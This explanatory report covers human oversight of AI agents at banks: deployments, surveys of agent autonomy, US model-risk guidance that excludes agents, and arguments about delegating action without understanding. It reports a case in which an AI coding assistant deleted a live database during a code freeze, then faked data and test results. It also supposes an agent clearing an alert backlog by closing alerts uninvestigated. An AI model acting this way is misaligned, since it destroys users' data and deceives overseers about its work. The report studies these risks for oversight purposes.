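# Human oversight of AI agents in financial institutions, and the risk of delegating action without understanding

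## What banks hand over to AI agents

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and can act through tools such as databases, payment systems or email. Banks, insurers and investment firms have adopted agents quickly since 2025, mostly for internal work like writing code and handling documents. Supervisors, the public authorities that oversee financial firms, pay particular attention to agents because they can complete tasks that earlier software could only advise on, such as sending a payment or closing an alert. A delegated action is a step like these that has effects outside the system and that the agent takes under authority from a firm or customer.

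*The Mills Review*, from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat customers and markets, describes a general move by firms from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. The worry is that firms will delegate actions to systems they do not understand. Understanding a system here means being able to say what it will do, why, and where it fails, well enough to predict and correct it. It matters whether the doubt is about the agent's grasp of its task, or about how well the employee who oversees the agent, or the firm, understands it.

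### Estimates, drafts and actions

Banks have used AI models for decades to produce estimates. A credit score estimates the chance that a borrower will default, and a fraud score estimates the chance that a card payment is fraudulent. (Bank guidance reserves the word "model" for quantitative methods of roughly this kind.) *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a market survey for the US non-profit FinRegLab, describes these systems as narrow and generally static, meaning that the same inputs give the same output until developers update the system with newer data.

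AI-written drafts became common after 2022 with large language models, which generate text. A draft can be a report, a summary or a piece of code, and the same request can produce different wording each time. Quick and colleagues note that because these models sometimes invent facts, many financial firms first used them as "copilots". The model makes a suggestion, and an employee signs it off and takes the final step, so a bad draft has no effect unless someone uses it.

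An action takes effect when the system performs it. To undo a bad one, someone has to recover the money or reopen the alert, if that is still possible.

A bank can set its software to block any card payment whose fraud score passes a threshold, and Quick and colleagues point out that trading programs have executed transactions within set boundaries for years. Someone wrote the card threshold down beforehand, and anyone with access can read it. An agent's AI model, by contrast, chooses the next step while the work is under way.

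### How an agent works

An agent handling an alert about a suspicious payment starts with a goal, such as establishing whether the alert deserves an investigation. It plans to look up the customer's past payments, then the recipient, then any earlier alerts. It issues a tool call, a structured request to another program, in this case a query to the payments database. The result comes back as text or data, and the AI model uses it to pick the next step. If the recipient turns out to be a company registered last month, the agent may drop its plan and search the company register instead. The agent repeats this loop until it reaches its goal or a limit, or passes the case to a person.

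Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, splits a financial agent into four layers that take in data, reason about it, form a strategy, and execute the strategy under controls. Gong argues that automation used to cover a single prediction within a piece of work and now extends to the whole sequence of steps. Many systems also divide the sequence among several agents, with one assigning tasks to the rest. These systems are harder to test. Quick and colleagues warn that checking each component alone may not show how the components behave together.

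In the example, the last tool determines whether the agent drafts or acts. If the agent can only write to a case file, it produces a recommendation, but with permission to change the alert's status, the same agent closes alerts. The AI model and its reasoning are identical in both versions, so a bank can move from recommendations to actions by changing a permission.

### Who approves what

People commonly stay involved in one of two ways. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a person monitors it and has the authority and the practical ability to intervene. Monitoring takes less staff time per case than reviewing every one, but it only works if the person notices trouble early enough to stop it.

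Before a private bank opens an account, it must establish where the client's wealth came from, as part of its anti-money-laundering checks. Bank of Singapore (2025), the private banking arm of the Singapore group OCBC, announced an example of the first arrangement, the Source of Wealth Assistant, which drafts the report on the client's wealth. Relationship managers, the employees who look after individual clients, used to work through hundreds of pages of documents such as tax notices, payslips and company filings, and a report took ten days. Now the manager uploads the documents, the tool checks the client's information against benchmarks such as salaries and company revenue, and the report takes an hour. The manager reviews and refines the draft, then submits it to internal review teams, who assess it under the bank's anti-money-laundering controls.

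So the draft passes through two sets of people before it is used. But the bank has also handed most of the reading to the AI agent. Ruth Yeo, a relationship manager quoted in the announcement, described the remaining work as verifying the uploaded details and refining the text. Someone who has not read the documents is less able to notice what a draft leaves out. The bank reports that accuracy has improved substantially but gives no error rate.

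OCBC (2026) has since gone further with HELIOS, a platform that gathers, verifies and assesses information about prospective clients before a relationship manager first engages with them. It maps their networks, supplies a credit risk profile and flags gaps in the file. OCBC says accounts can now open in 15 business days, against an industry median of about six weeks. Relationship managers and review teams keep "ultimate accountability" for review, judgment and decisions. The platform is still new. Reuters reported in July 2026 that more than 100 relationship managers had begun using it over five months and that roughly 50 clients had completed the process.

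HELIOS also affects how banks divide up control, a system they call the three lines of defence. The first line is the business that takes a risk, here the relationship managers who want to win clients. The second is the risk and compliance functions, which challenge the first. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two do their jobs. With HELIOS, OCBC's compliance function will also pass promising prospects to the relationship managers. Loretta Yuen, the group's head of legal and compliance, presented this as a gain, with compliance "originating opportunities" for the business. It may well be one, but the second line is useful to a bank because it can say no, and a department that has proposed a client has some reason to want that client accepted.

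*Why agentic is so hard* (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2025), a briefing from the research firm Evident, describes Ask David, a JPMorganChase tool that answers financial advisers' questions about investments. A supervising agent plans the answer and calls on three others, which query databases, search the firm's documents and run analytics. When the system has low confidence in part of an answer, it brings in a human expert. The adviser still decides what to do with the answer, but the expert sees only the cases that the system marks as doubtful. If the system makes a mistake with high confidence, the answer goes to the adviser without expert review.

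None of these three tools moves money. Tools that do are harder to find. The Singapore bank DBS has used a Visa system to pilot card payments initiated by a customer's agent. Fintech News Singapore reports that the bank, as card issuer, and the card network hold the controls. The report does not specify whether the customer confirms each purchase. The Spanish bank BBVA offers a financial coach that automatically sets aside customers' money in digital piggy banks, according to Mousavizadeh and Ayles, who described it in mid-2025 as in its infancy. Savings transfers are a sensible starting point because a mistake leaves the money with the customer.

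In June 2025, Mousavizadeh and Ayles also asked bank executives why they were holding back. One said the struggle was to understand why agents act as they do, and that monitoring becomes harder as tasks become more complex. Another said connecting agents to the bank's old computer systems was the hardest part. Adoption has grown since then.

### How many firms let agents act

The most detailed official count is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run jointly with the FCA. It drew responses from 196 firms, of which 105 completed the full version with its questions about agents. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of those 105 had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The firms also reported how much freedom their agents have:

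| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Initiate and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, so a firm can evidently appear in several rows. Headlines focused on the 2%, which is about two firms. The 46% is more relevant to delegated action, because an agent that executes within predefined rules presumably does so without a person approving each step. That puts the human on the loop at best. Oversight of that kind depends on monitoring, and only around half of the firms reported ongoing monitoring of their AI systems.

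Most of these actions don't seem to involve customers' money. The most common agents were for office productivity and coding. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the *Financial Times*. Gong considers this "bounded autonomy", in which agents serve as supervised assistants and tightly constrained executors, the most plausible arrangement in the near term.

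In the same survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood such third-party systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about safety, 凤凰网 reports. The sample is small, and because the firms were describing themselves, the 24% is, if anything, probably too high.

Results from other surveys are quite different. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 352 financial firms around the world, along with AI vendors and regulators. It found that 52% of the firms were adopting agentic AI, the usual name for systems made of agents, with 29% running pilots and 23% at a more mature stage. Adoption was higher among financial technology companies (57%) than among traditional institutions (45%). The report describes the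 52% as "active adoption", while the university's news item, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), describes the same figure as "experimenting".

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That is about 58% of all the firms surveyed, compared with 2% in the British survey. The samples differ, but much of the gap is probably due to different meanings of "autonomy". If the term includes acting within predefined rules, the British figure is at least 46%, which is much closer to the Alliance's.

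The word "agent" has no settled meaning in banking. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which sets common standards for bank supervision in the EU, defines agentic AI as systems that run on large language models and perform specific actions with a high level of autonomy, based on certain rules (*Risk Assessment Questionnaire (RAQ)*, 2026). Bank of Singapore adds that such systems keep improving through memory and learning, which would exclude an agent that retains nothing from one case to the next. A year before publishing its definition, the EBA (2025) reported that 55% of the banks it surveyed used general-purpose or agentic AI in consumer-facing processes, but this figure does not separate agents from ordinary chatbots. Quick and colleagues found that people in the industry also use "agent" for advice tools that cannot take action. Amazon's cloud business, which itself sells agent software,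 warns of "agent washing", the relabelling of basic automation as agents, according to PYMNTS's *AWS and Microsoft Present Agentic AI's Banking Business Case*. In *An agentic bank?*, written for the trade publication Risk.net, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise treating banks' adoption claims with some scepticism.

Descriptions of the Source of Wealth Assistant differ in how autonomous they make it sound. In the 2025 announcement, a manager uploads documents and the tool writes a report. OCBC's *Driving customer centricity through AI, Digital and Data* says the same tool "independently initiates and coordinates tasks", finds gaps in the data and prompts follow-ups. In both accounts the bank receives a draft, but a survey that covers only whether firms use agents would group the tool with a system that sends payments. The British survey is more useful than the others because it also covered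 what the agents are allowed to do.

### Rules and guidance

What a supervisor can demand of these firms depends partly on whether it relies on a binding rule or on guidance. A binding rule is a statute, or a regulation that an authority has adopted under powers from the legislature. The authority can penalise a bank simply for breaking one. Supervisory guidance sets out what a supervisor regards as sound practice. It creates no legal duty by itself, and a bank may depart from it for a good reason. Banks still take guidance seriously, because examiners, who inspect banks, refer to it when they judge whether a bank controls its risks.

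For now, some authorities are not rushing to add binding rules for agents. The FCA review found that AI was developing faster than earlier technologies had, but concluded that this was no reason to "rush to write rules". Since 2011, banks in the United States have also governed decisions delegated to models under guidance rather than binding rules.

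## Model risk management and why agents fall outside it

Model risk management is how a bank controls the harm its models can do, through an inventory, testing, independent validation, monitoring and governance. In the US, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, issued guidance on it on 4 April 2011, known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017. On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which is shorter and does not cover AI agents or generative AI.

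### The 2011 guidance

The OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a quantitative method that applies theories, techniques and assumptions to turn data into numerical estimates. The inputs can be opinions, as long as the output is a number. A credit-scoring formula is therefore a model, and so is a formula that turns loan officers' judgments into an expected loss. A written credit memo is not a model, however much analysis went into it.

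Model risk arises mainly in two ways. A model can be wrong because someone chose unsuitable data, made a coding error or took a shortcut in the mathematics. Or a sound model can be used outside the conditions it was built for. A bank might apply a score built for credit cards to mortgages, or keep using it after customers' behaviour has changed. More testing of the code won't catch such misuse. The people who make decisions with the model have to know its limits, so model risk management has always required overseers to understand the model.

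The main safeguard is effective challenge, which means critical analysis by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. All three qualities are necessary. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch has a reason to approve the model, one who can't follow the mathematics will miss its flaws, and managers can ignore one who lacks standing. The OCC and the Federal Reserve also warned against relying on a model's users for challenge, because users seldom question results that favour them. For example, a lending team is unlikely to object to a scoring model that approves too many of its customers.

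The division of work follows the three lines of defence, and the second line organises the validation and can restrict a model's use.

### What changed in 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and most of the older structure. It covers less, however, and puts less pressure on banks:

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Quantitative methods in general | Complex quantitative methods only |
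| Model risk | Adverse consequences, including damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one | "Common industry practice" |
| Banks concerned | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Departing from the guidance | Contrary to supervisors' expectations | No supervisory criticism |

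The narrower definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as staff do in spreadsheets. In 2011 the supervisors had described home-made spreadsheets as "particularly prone to model risk", and a spreadsheet error later turned up in a risk model that JPMorgan used during its "London Whale" trading losses of 2012. A complex model built in a spreadsheet presumably still counts. The definition also excludes rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The guidance therefore probably doesn't cover a rule that blocks every card payment with a fraud score above 90, though it does cover the model that calculates the score.

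The agencies also expect the guidance to be relevant to banks below the $30 billion threshold if they rely on many models or complex ones, or if their business goes beyond traditional community banking.

The bottom row of the table may be the most important. Guidance was never binding, but examiners could criticise a bank for falling short of it. The agencies have now ruled that out, though a footnote says they may still act over violations of law, or over "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. So an examiner can't fault a bank merely for skipping a validation, but can if the unvalidated model leads it into reckless lending. Supervisors will probably step in later as a result, when the damage is easier to see.

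The agencies also withdrew older documents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, lists among them a 1997 text on examining credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on models banks use against money laundering. A bank that lets an agent close money-laundering alerts can therefore rely on neither the 2021 statement nor the guidance that replaced it.

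### A credit-scoring model from start to finish

Suppose a bank with $80 billion in assets builds a model to estimate the chance that an applicant for a personal loan will default within a year. The developers first write down the model's purpose, then choose data and a method to suit it. They test the model on loans they set aside when building it, including some from a later period.

Next the bank works out how much risk the model carries. Inherent risk comes from the model's assumptions, its complexity, the quality of its inputs and the gaps in its data. It goes up if the developers used five years of loans with no recession in that period. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model's output, which the bank can often express in money, here $6 billion of loans. The bank uses judgment to assess how much risk the model's purpose adds. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies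 generally see more risk in a model that helps a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks than in other models.

Exposure and purpose determine the model's materiality, which determines how much oversight it needs. The loan model ranks high on both. If the marketing department used the same model only to decide who receives a brochure, the inherent risk would be the same, but the bank could treat the model as immaterial. The bank would then only have to identify the model, monitor its performance and notice if someone started using it for something more important.

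Validation usually comes before the first loan. It starts with conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design makes sense. Validators ask why the developers chose each variable and whether past borrowers resemble current applicants. They also change the inputs slightly to see how the output responds. If an extra $100 of annual income moves the estimated chance of default from 2% to 9%, something is wrong. Where theory is hard to check, the 2026 guidance lets validators compare the model with others or use interpretability measures, which estimate how much each input contributed to a result.

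The validators might find that the data contain almost no self-employed borrowers. If the bank has effective challenge, the validators can get the model rebuilt or stop its use for those applicants, even when the lending team objects. In an urgent case, the bank may start using a model before validation is complete, with limits on its use or closer monitoring in the meantime.

The model also goes into the inventory. In 2011 the supervisors suggested that each entry list the model's purpose, inputs, restrictions, responsible staff and validation dates. The 2026 guidance has no such list and leaves the bank to decide what it needs to record to understand the risks.

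After a year, the bank can compare the estimates with what borrowers did. This is called outcomes analysis. In its best-known form, back-testing, the bank checks forecasts against results from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. If the model gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, the bank expects 200 defaults. If the defaults are independent, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14, and the count should fall between 173 and 227 about 95% of the time. A realistic range is wider, because a recession hits many borrowers at once. If 310 borrowers default, the bank has to find out why. Back-testing cannot check the model's estimates for rejected applicants, because the bank never learns whether they would have repaid.

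The bank also monitors the model on an ongoing basis to catch changes in customers, products or the economy that make it less reliable. Loan officers sometimes override the score. In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve treated frequent overrides, and overrides that consistently improve results, as signs that a model needs revision. If the bank rebuilds the model, it can run the old and new versions side by side to see which better matches the outcomes.

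The bank also has to consider its models together, because several can fail at once. The agencies call this aggregate risk. If the model that estimates how much money to set aside for bad loans uses the same credit bureau data as the loan model, a single error in that data makes both wrong.

A bank that bought the score from a vendor would still have to do most of this work. The vendor may keep its code and data secret, but the bank has to understand the design, validate the product and monitor the results. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that cannot see the code should rely more on benchmarking and on testing how small changes to the inputs affect the score. It should also have a plan in case the vendor withdraws the product.

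### What footnote 3 says

The third footnote of SR 26-2, attached to the definition of a model, excludes generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving." A bank still has to choose suitable controls for anything the guidance does not cover, and its own risk management practices should guide that choice. The guidance's principles apply to traditional statistical models and to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic.

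A machine-learning credit score is therefore still in scope. An agent is out of scope, but the bank is still supposed to control it. The agencies say they excluded agents because the technology is new and changing, and they do not suggest that it carries little risk.

Many agents would have fit the definition of a model poorly anyway. The language model inside an agent calculates probabilities for each next piece of text, which are quantitative estimates of a sort, but the bank uses the resulting text or action. An agent that closes an alert gives the bank no estimate, whereas one that rates clients' credit risk from 1 to 10 arguably does. Under a footnote in the 2011 guidance, banks were supposed to put more qualitative approaches outside the definition through "a rigorous control process" too. The 2026 footnote is less firm and leaves the bank to work out which controls are appropriate.

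The agencies do not define "agentic", and the guidance can cover one part of a process but not another. For example, an agent might collect an applicant's documents, call the loan model for a score and approve the loan. The guidance covers the model's score but not the agent that decides when to call the model and how to use the result. If the agent sends the model a business loan application, which its developers never designed it to score, that is the kind of misuse both versions of the guidance warn about. A bank could reasonably treat the agent as a user of the model and examine it as one, though the footnote doesn't settle the point.

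### Applying the discipline to an agent

A bank can voluntarily apply its model risk practices to agents. Some of these practices need only small changes to work for an agent that investigates and closes alerts about suspicious payments. The inventory entry has to include the agent's tools and permissions as well as its AI model. Exposure should reflect what the agent can do, such as how many alerts it could close before anyone noticed a problem. Aggregate risk matters more than usual because many agents may run on the same vendor's AI model and share its flaws.

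Validators can only partly assess an agent's conceptual soundness. They can review everything the bank designed, including the agent's instructions, its data sources and the rules for when it must pass a case to a person. They can't review the AI model in the same way, because vendors rarely disclose all of their training data and no theory connects the model's billions of parameters to a decision to close an alert. But validators can adapt the practice of making small changes to the inputs. They can reword an alert, reorder the documents or change the customer's name, and see whether the decision changes when it shouldn't. They also need to run the same case several times, because an agent can give different answers to the same input.

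Knowing when to stop testing is harder for an agent than for a loan model. A loan model might take forty numbers, and validators can try extreme values of each one. An agent reads emails, contracts and web pages, so nobody can list the possible inputs. The OCC and the Federal Reserve advised banks in 2011 to notice when a model approaches the limits of the range in which it works well. Those limits are hard to identify when the input is free text. Outsiders also have more influence over an agent. An applicant who lies about income changes one number in the loan model, but someone who writes a misleading payment description may change what the agent investigates.

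Outcomes analysis is the hardest part of model risk management to apply to agents. The loan model makes one forecast per applicant, and repayment eventually shows how accurate the forecasts were. The agent produces a chain of queries and decisions, with no single estimate to back-test. Specialists can re-examine a sample of its closed alerts, but a small sample can easily miss rare errors. If they check 500 alerts and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that closes 20,000 alerts a month would close up to 120 of them wrongly.

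The specialists may be wrong too, and the bank may never learn whether the customer was laundering money. Older statistical models for detecting money laundering have the same weakness. An agent can also reach the right decision in the wrong way. If it closes a harmless alert without looking up the recipient, validators who check only the final decision will count it as a success, so they have to examine the steps as well.

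Ongoing monitoring is the part of model risk management that applies best to agents. A bank can track how often the agent asks for help and how often staff reverse its decisions, much as it tracks overrides of a credit score. Frequent reversals are a clear warning, but rare ones are harder to interpret because they could mean either that the agent is accurate or that staff have stopped checking.

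Vendor updates are a more serious problem. The 2011 guidance called for strict controls that let only approved people alter a model's code and required the bank to log changes and validate material ones before using them. A bank that accesses an AI model through a vendor's connection doesn't control the code. The vendor can update the model, which can change the agent's behaviour even though the bank has changed nothing. The bank's validation then applies only to the earlier version of the system.

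The bank can ask for advance notice and a fixed version, then run the old and new versions on the same test cases. This works only while the vendor keeps the old version available. The bank also needs some knowledge of the system, and few firms in the Bank of England's survey claimed to understand third-party AI in depth. The OCC seems to accept that model risk management needs adapting. In November, it gave its examiners a framework (OCC, 2026) under which some model risk principles "may be instructive" for agents, with changes to account for unpredictable output and continuous updates, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

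### Restraint or a gap

Some commentators regard the exclusion as sensible restraint. Chris Stanley argues in American Banker (*Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*) that the technology is moving too fast for any fixed framework and that existing expectations still apply to banks. Stanley also sees a change of purpose, since the 2011 guidance was about the danger of using bad models and the new guidance also recognises a danger in not using models.

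This fits the general approach of Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. In July 2026 she said that banks should decide for themselves how best to use new technology (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Bowman*). She has also called for lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). But the footnote excludes low-risk and high-risk uses alike, from a tool that summarises meetings to an agent that approves loans.

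*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to resolve concerns about AI, and especially agents, by themselves. It cites a 978% rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025, and large gaps in standard insurance policies. The rise is measured from a low base, because there was very little generative AI to sue over in 2021. The insurance gaps are a better argument, since a bank without cover pays for an agent's mistakes itself.

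*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have taken the matter to Congress and want it to move in the opposite direction from the banking agencies. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wants the agencies to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, because these policies could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks.

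The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), one of the industry's main trade groups, had not asked for an exclusion either. In October 2025 it wanted regulators to clarify how the model risk guidance applied to AI and advised against a comprehensive overhaul. Six months later, the agencies said the guidance doesn't apply to agents.

The OCC has supplied some evidence for the critics. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), a law firm's summary of an OCC risk report, quotes the office as expecting that banks "may consider expanding" agentic AI to "material financial decisions". The office also listed poor explainability and unsettled validation methods among the challenges. SR 26-2 calls for more rigorous oversight where materiality is higher. An agent that makes material decisions should therefore need at least as much oversight as a credit score, yet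 the guidance covers credit scores but not agents.

Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, is less worried about the missing guidance. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), he argues that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. Even without new guidance, examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters.

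The case for restraint is convincing on technical matters, because any detailed test for agents that the agencies had written in April 2026 might well be out of date by now. But much of the guidance is not technical, and the agencies could have extended those parts to agents without prescribing any tests. A bank can list its systems, rank them by materiality and give independent people the power to stop one, whatever AI model it uses.

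Including agents in SR 26-2 would also have changed less than some critics imply, because a bank that ignores the guidance faces no criticism for that alone. The main loss is probably inside the bank, where validators have no agreed US standard to point to when a business unit wants to launch an agent they have been unable to test properly. Strong risk departments can manage without one, but weaker departments, which most need the help, may find it harder to say no. International banks may also have other standards to meet. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consultancy CRA, describes countries' approaches to AI risk as increasingly divergent.

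### The promised request for information

The agencies presented the exclusion as provisional. In the April bulletin, the OCC announced that the three agencies would "in the near future" issue a request for information, a public call for comments that often precedes guidance. The request would cover model risk management generally and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. Goodwin took the plan as a signal that formal guidance on AI would follow.

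CRA still described the request as planned on 9 July, and there was no sign by late November 2026 that the agencies had issued it. The agencies made a broader request in 2021, together with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the supervisor of credit unions. *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence* covered how firms used AI, how they governed and controlled it, and what difficulties they had met. Banks did not yet have agents of the current kind, so the answers are of limited use for deciding how to validate one.

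The agencies are further along with a separate proposal on the risks of relying on outside suppliers. They extended its comment period in November, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). Many agents run on a vendor's AI model, so the guidance could affect those agents before the agencies decide whether model risk management should cover them.

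## The argument that action without understanding invites failure

Model risk management assumes that somebody at the bank understands each model well enough to know when not to trust it. Many people in finance worry that banks are giving agents authority without understanding them that well. Fintech News Singapore writes that "every layer of autonomy added without sufficient comprehension is another layer of exposure". According to the law firm Burges Salmon (2026), the FCA's chief executive said at a 2026 industry event that investors will be wary of delegating "important decisions to systems they don't understand".

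Behind both remarks is an argument with four premises:

1. An agent with authority to act will meet cases that its designers did not foresee.
2. Handling such a case well needs understanding, either in the agent or in someone able to step in.
3. In some of these cases, the understanding is absent or comes too late.
4. Actions, unlike drafts, take effect before anyone can correct them.

The conclusion is that failures will occur and that some will be costly.

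*Are we sleepwalking into an agentic AI crisis?* (Damle, 2025), an article in the American Bankers Association's journal, describes a case from outside banking that fits the pattern. An AI coding assistant from the software company Replit reportedly deleted a start-up's live database during a code freeze, when nobody should change the software. It then generated fake data, including 4,000 nonexistent users, and falsified test results. The deletion took effect at once, and the fake data presumably made it harder to find out what had happened.

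As it stands, the conclusion is almost trivial, because every process in a bank fails sometimes. A bank needs to know how much the failures will cost. Suppose an agent releases 240,000 payments a year, and 0.5% of them, or 1,200, are of a kind that nobody foresaw. The agent mishandles 10% of those, and staff stop three quarters of the bad payments in time. That leaves 30 bad payments a year, which cost $150,000 if the average loss is $5,000. In general:

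expected loss = N × u × m × (1 − c) × L

Here N is the number of payments, u the share that are unforeseen, m the share of those that the agent mishandles, c the share of its errors that staff stop in time, and L the average loss. The premises amount to a claim that the product is too large to ignore. A critic can argue that one of the factors is small, or that the same calculation gives a larger loss when the bank's own staff handle the payments.

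### What the agent understands

Philosophers have mostly written about the agent's own understanding. Dennett's *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine* finds "competence without comprehension" in the work of Charles Darwin and Alan Turing. Natural selection produces complex organisms without understanding anything. Computers used to be people, who had to understand mathematics to do their jobs. Turing realised that a machine could do the same work without knowing what arithmetic is.

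The phrase counts against the argument as much as for it, because if a machine can calculate perfectly without understanding arithmetic, good work doesn't always need understanding. Dennett (2015), in *The Singularity*, therefore sees the danger in "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". He doesn't object to machines that have proved reliable, and he thinks doctors would have a moral duty to use a diagnostic system's results if it turned out to be better than human experts.

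Dennett sets two conditions: that people don't delude themselves about what the machine can do, and that they keep their own skills. He considers the first especially hard to meet, because people have credited machines with too much understanding ever since Eliza, an early chatbot. A bank manager who reads an agent's fluent summary of a payment dispute may assume that the agent can also be trusted to settle the dispute, which is a different skill.

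Floridi (2023) argues in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* that large language models can act successfully even though they process the form of a text and not its meaning. "We have liberated agency from intelligence", he writes. He also calls these systems brittle, meaning that their performance collapses suddenly instead of declining gradually. If that is right, a long run of good results gives little warning of failure.

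Floridi's examples come from early 2023, when ChatGPT failed to name the only daughter of Laura's mother. Current AI models solve such puzzles easily, so these examples no longer support his case. But he has kept the position. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of a later lecture, still describes AI as acting effectively without any understanding or genuine reasoning.

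Others doubt that acting can be separated so cleanly from understanding. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper from the University of Michigan, treats agency as central to how intelligence develops, in machines as well as in nature. *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* questions what basis people still have for denying that deep learning systems, which include language models, understand anything. *Understanding Is a Process* proposes a more practical approach, in which researchers assess understanding by testing where a system succeeds and where it fails.

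A bank can adopt the practical approach without settling the philosophical question, but that approach creates a problem for the argument that action without understanding invites failure. If understanding means an inner grasp of meaning, Turing's machine suggests that an agent might handle an unforeseen case well without it. If understanding means doing well on a wide range of cases, including new ones, the claim that unforeseen cases need understanding is true only by definition. Either way, the bank needs evidence beforehand of how the agent will handle such cases.

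### What the overseer understands

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), was more concerned with the people in charge. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) discussed programs that learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat their programmers, sometimes with tactics the programmers had not foreseen. Wiener therefore rejected the popular view that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it.

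He granted that people might eventually understand every part of such a machine's behaviour, but by then the machine may have finished its task, and criticism would come too late to matter. He argued that human understanding has to keep pace with the machine's performance to prevent disasters. In one of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt on a huge stock of bottles that nobody will buy, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

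Wiener's point comes down to a comparison of times. An overseer can prevent the harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to intervene < time until the harm is irreversible.

If an agent wrongly closes an alert, the bank may have weeks to reopen it before more suspicious money moves, but an instant payment to a fraudster can become impossible to recover within minutes.

The power to stop a machine isn't enough either. Wiener compared the overseer to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand because the body sends no information about its position. A bank employee who can switch off an agent but can't clearly see what it is doing has much the same difficulty.

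Supervisors share this concern about speed. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, told Reuters that agents bring new risks primarily because of "the ability for something to be done at pace", according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). A person could approve every action first, but Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, called a human in the loop for all agent actions "unlikely to be realistic", as FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reports. Many actions will then depend on a human on the loop, who monitors the agent and faces the problem Wiener described of having to intervene before the action is complete.

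### What the firm understands about its own work

A firm may not know how its own processes work. Suppose a bank's written procedure tells staff to release a client's payment once the documents match. In practice, staff always telephone one client first because fraudsters have twice impersonated its finance director, but nobody has written this down. An agent that follows the written procedure perfectly will release the next fraudulent payment. Bolton (2026), in *Financial Services' next AI risk is the workflow nobody can explain*, argues that firms need to see a workflow from end to end before they can use agents on a large scale.

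Firms can also be unclear about what they want. Wiener warned that if people can't interfere with a machine once it starts, they had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". A bank that tells an agent to clear its backlog of alerts probably wants it to investigate them, but the agent could also clear the backlog by closing every alert without investigating.

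The argument changes with the kind of understanding that is missing, and so does the remedy:

| Whose understanding is missing | Typical failure | What helps | Effect of a more capable AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's | It misjudges an unusual case | Better AI models, broader tests | Fewer failures |
| The overseer's | Nobody notices or understands in time | Slower actions, better information | Possibly more failures, because the agent does more and does it faster |
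| The firm's | The agent follows a wrong description of the work | Finding out how staff do the work | Little change unless the agent spots the gap |

Bankers who point to better AI models and critics who point to overstretched reviewers can both be right, because progress in AI weakens one version of the argument and may strengthen another.

### Banks already rely on people and systems they can't explain

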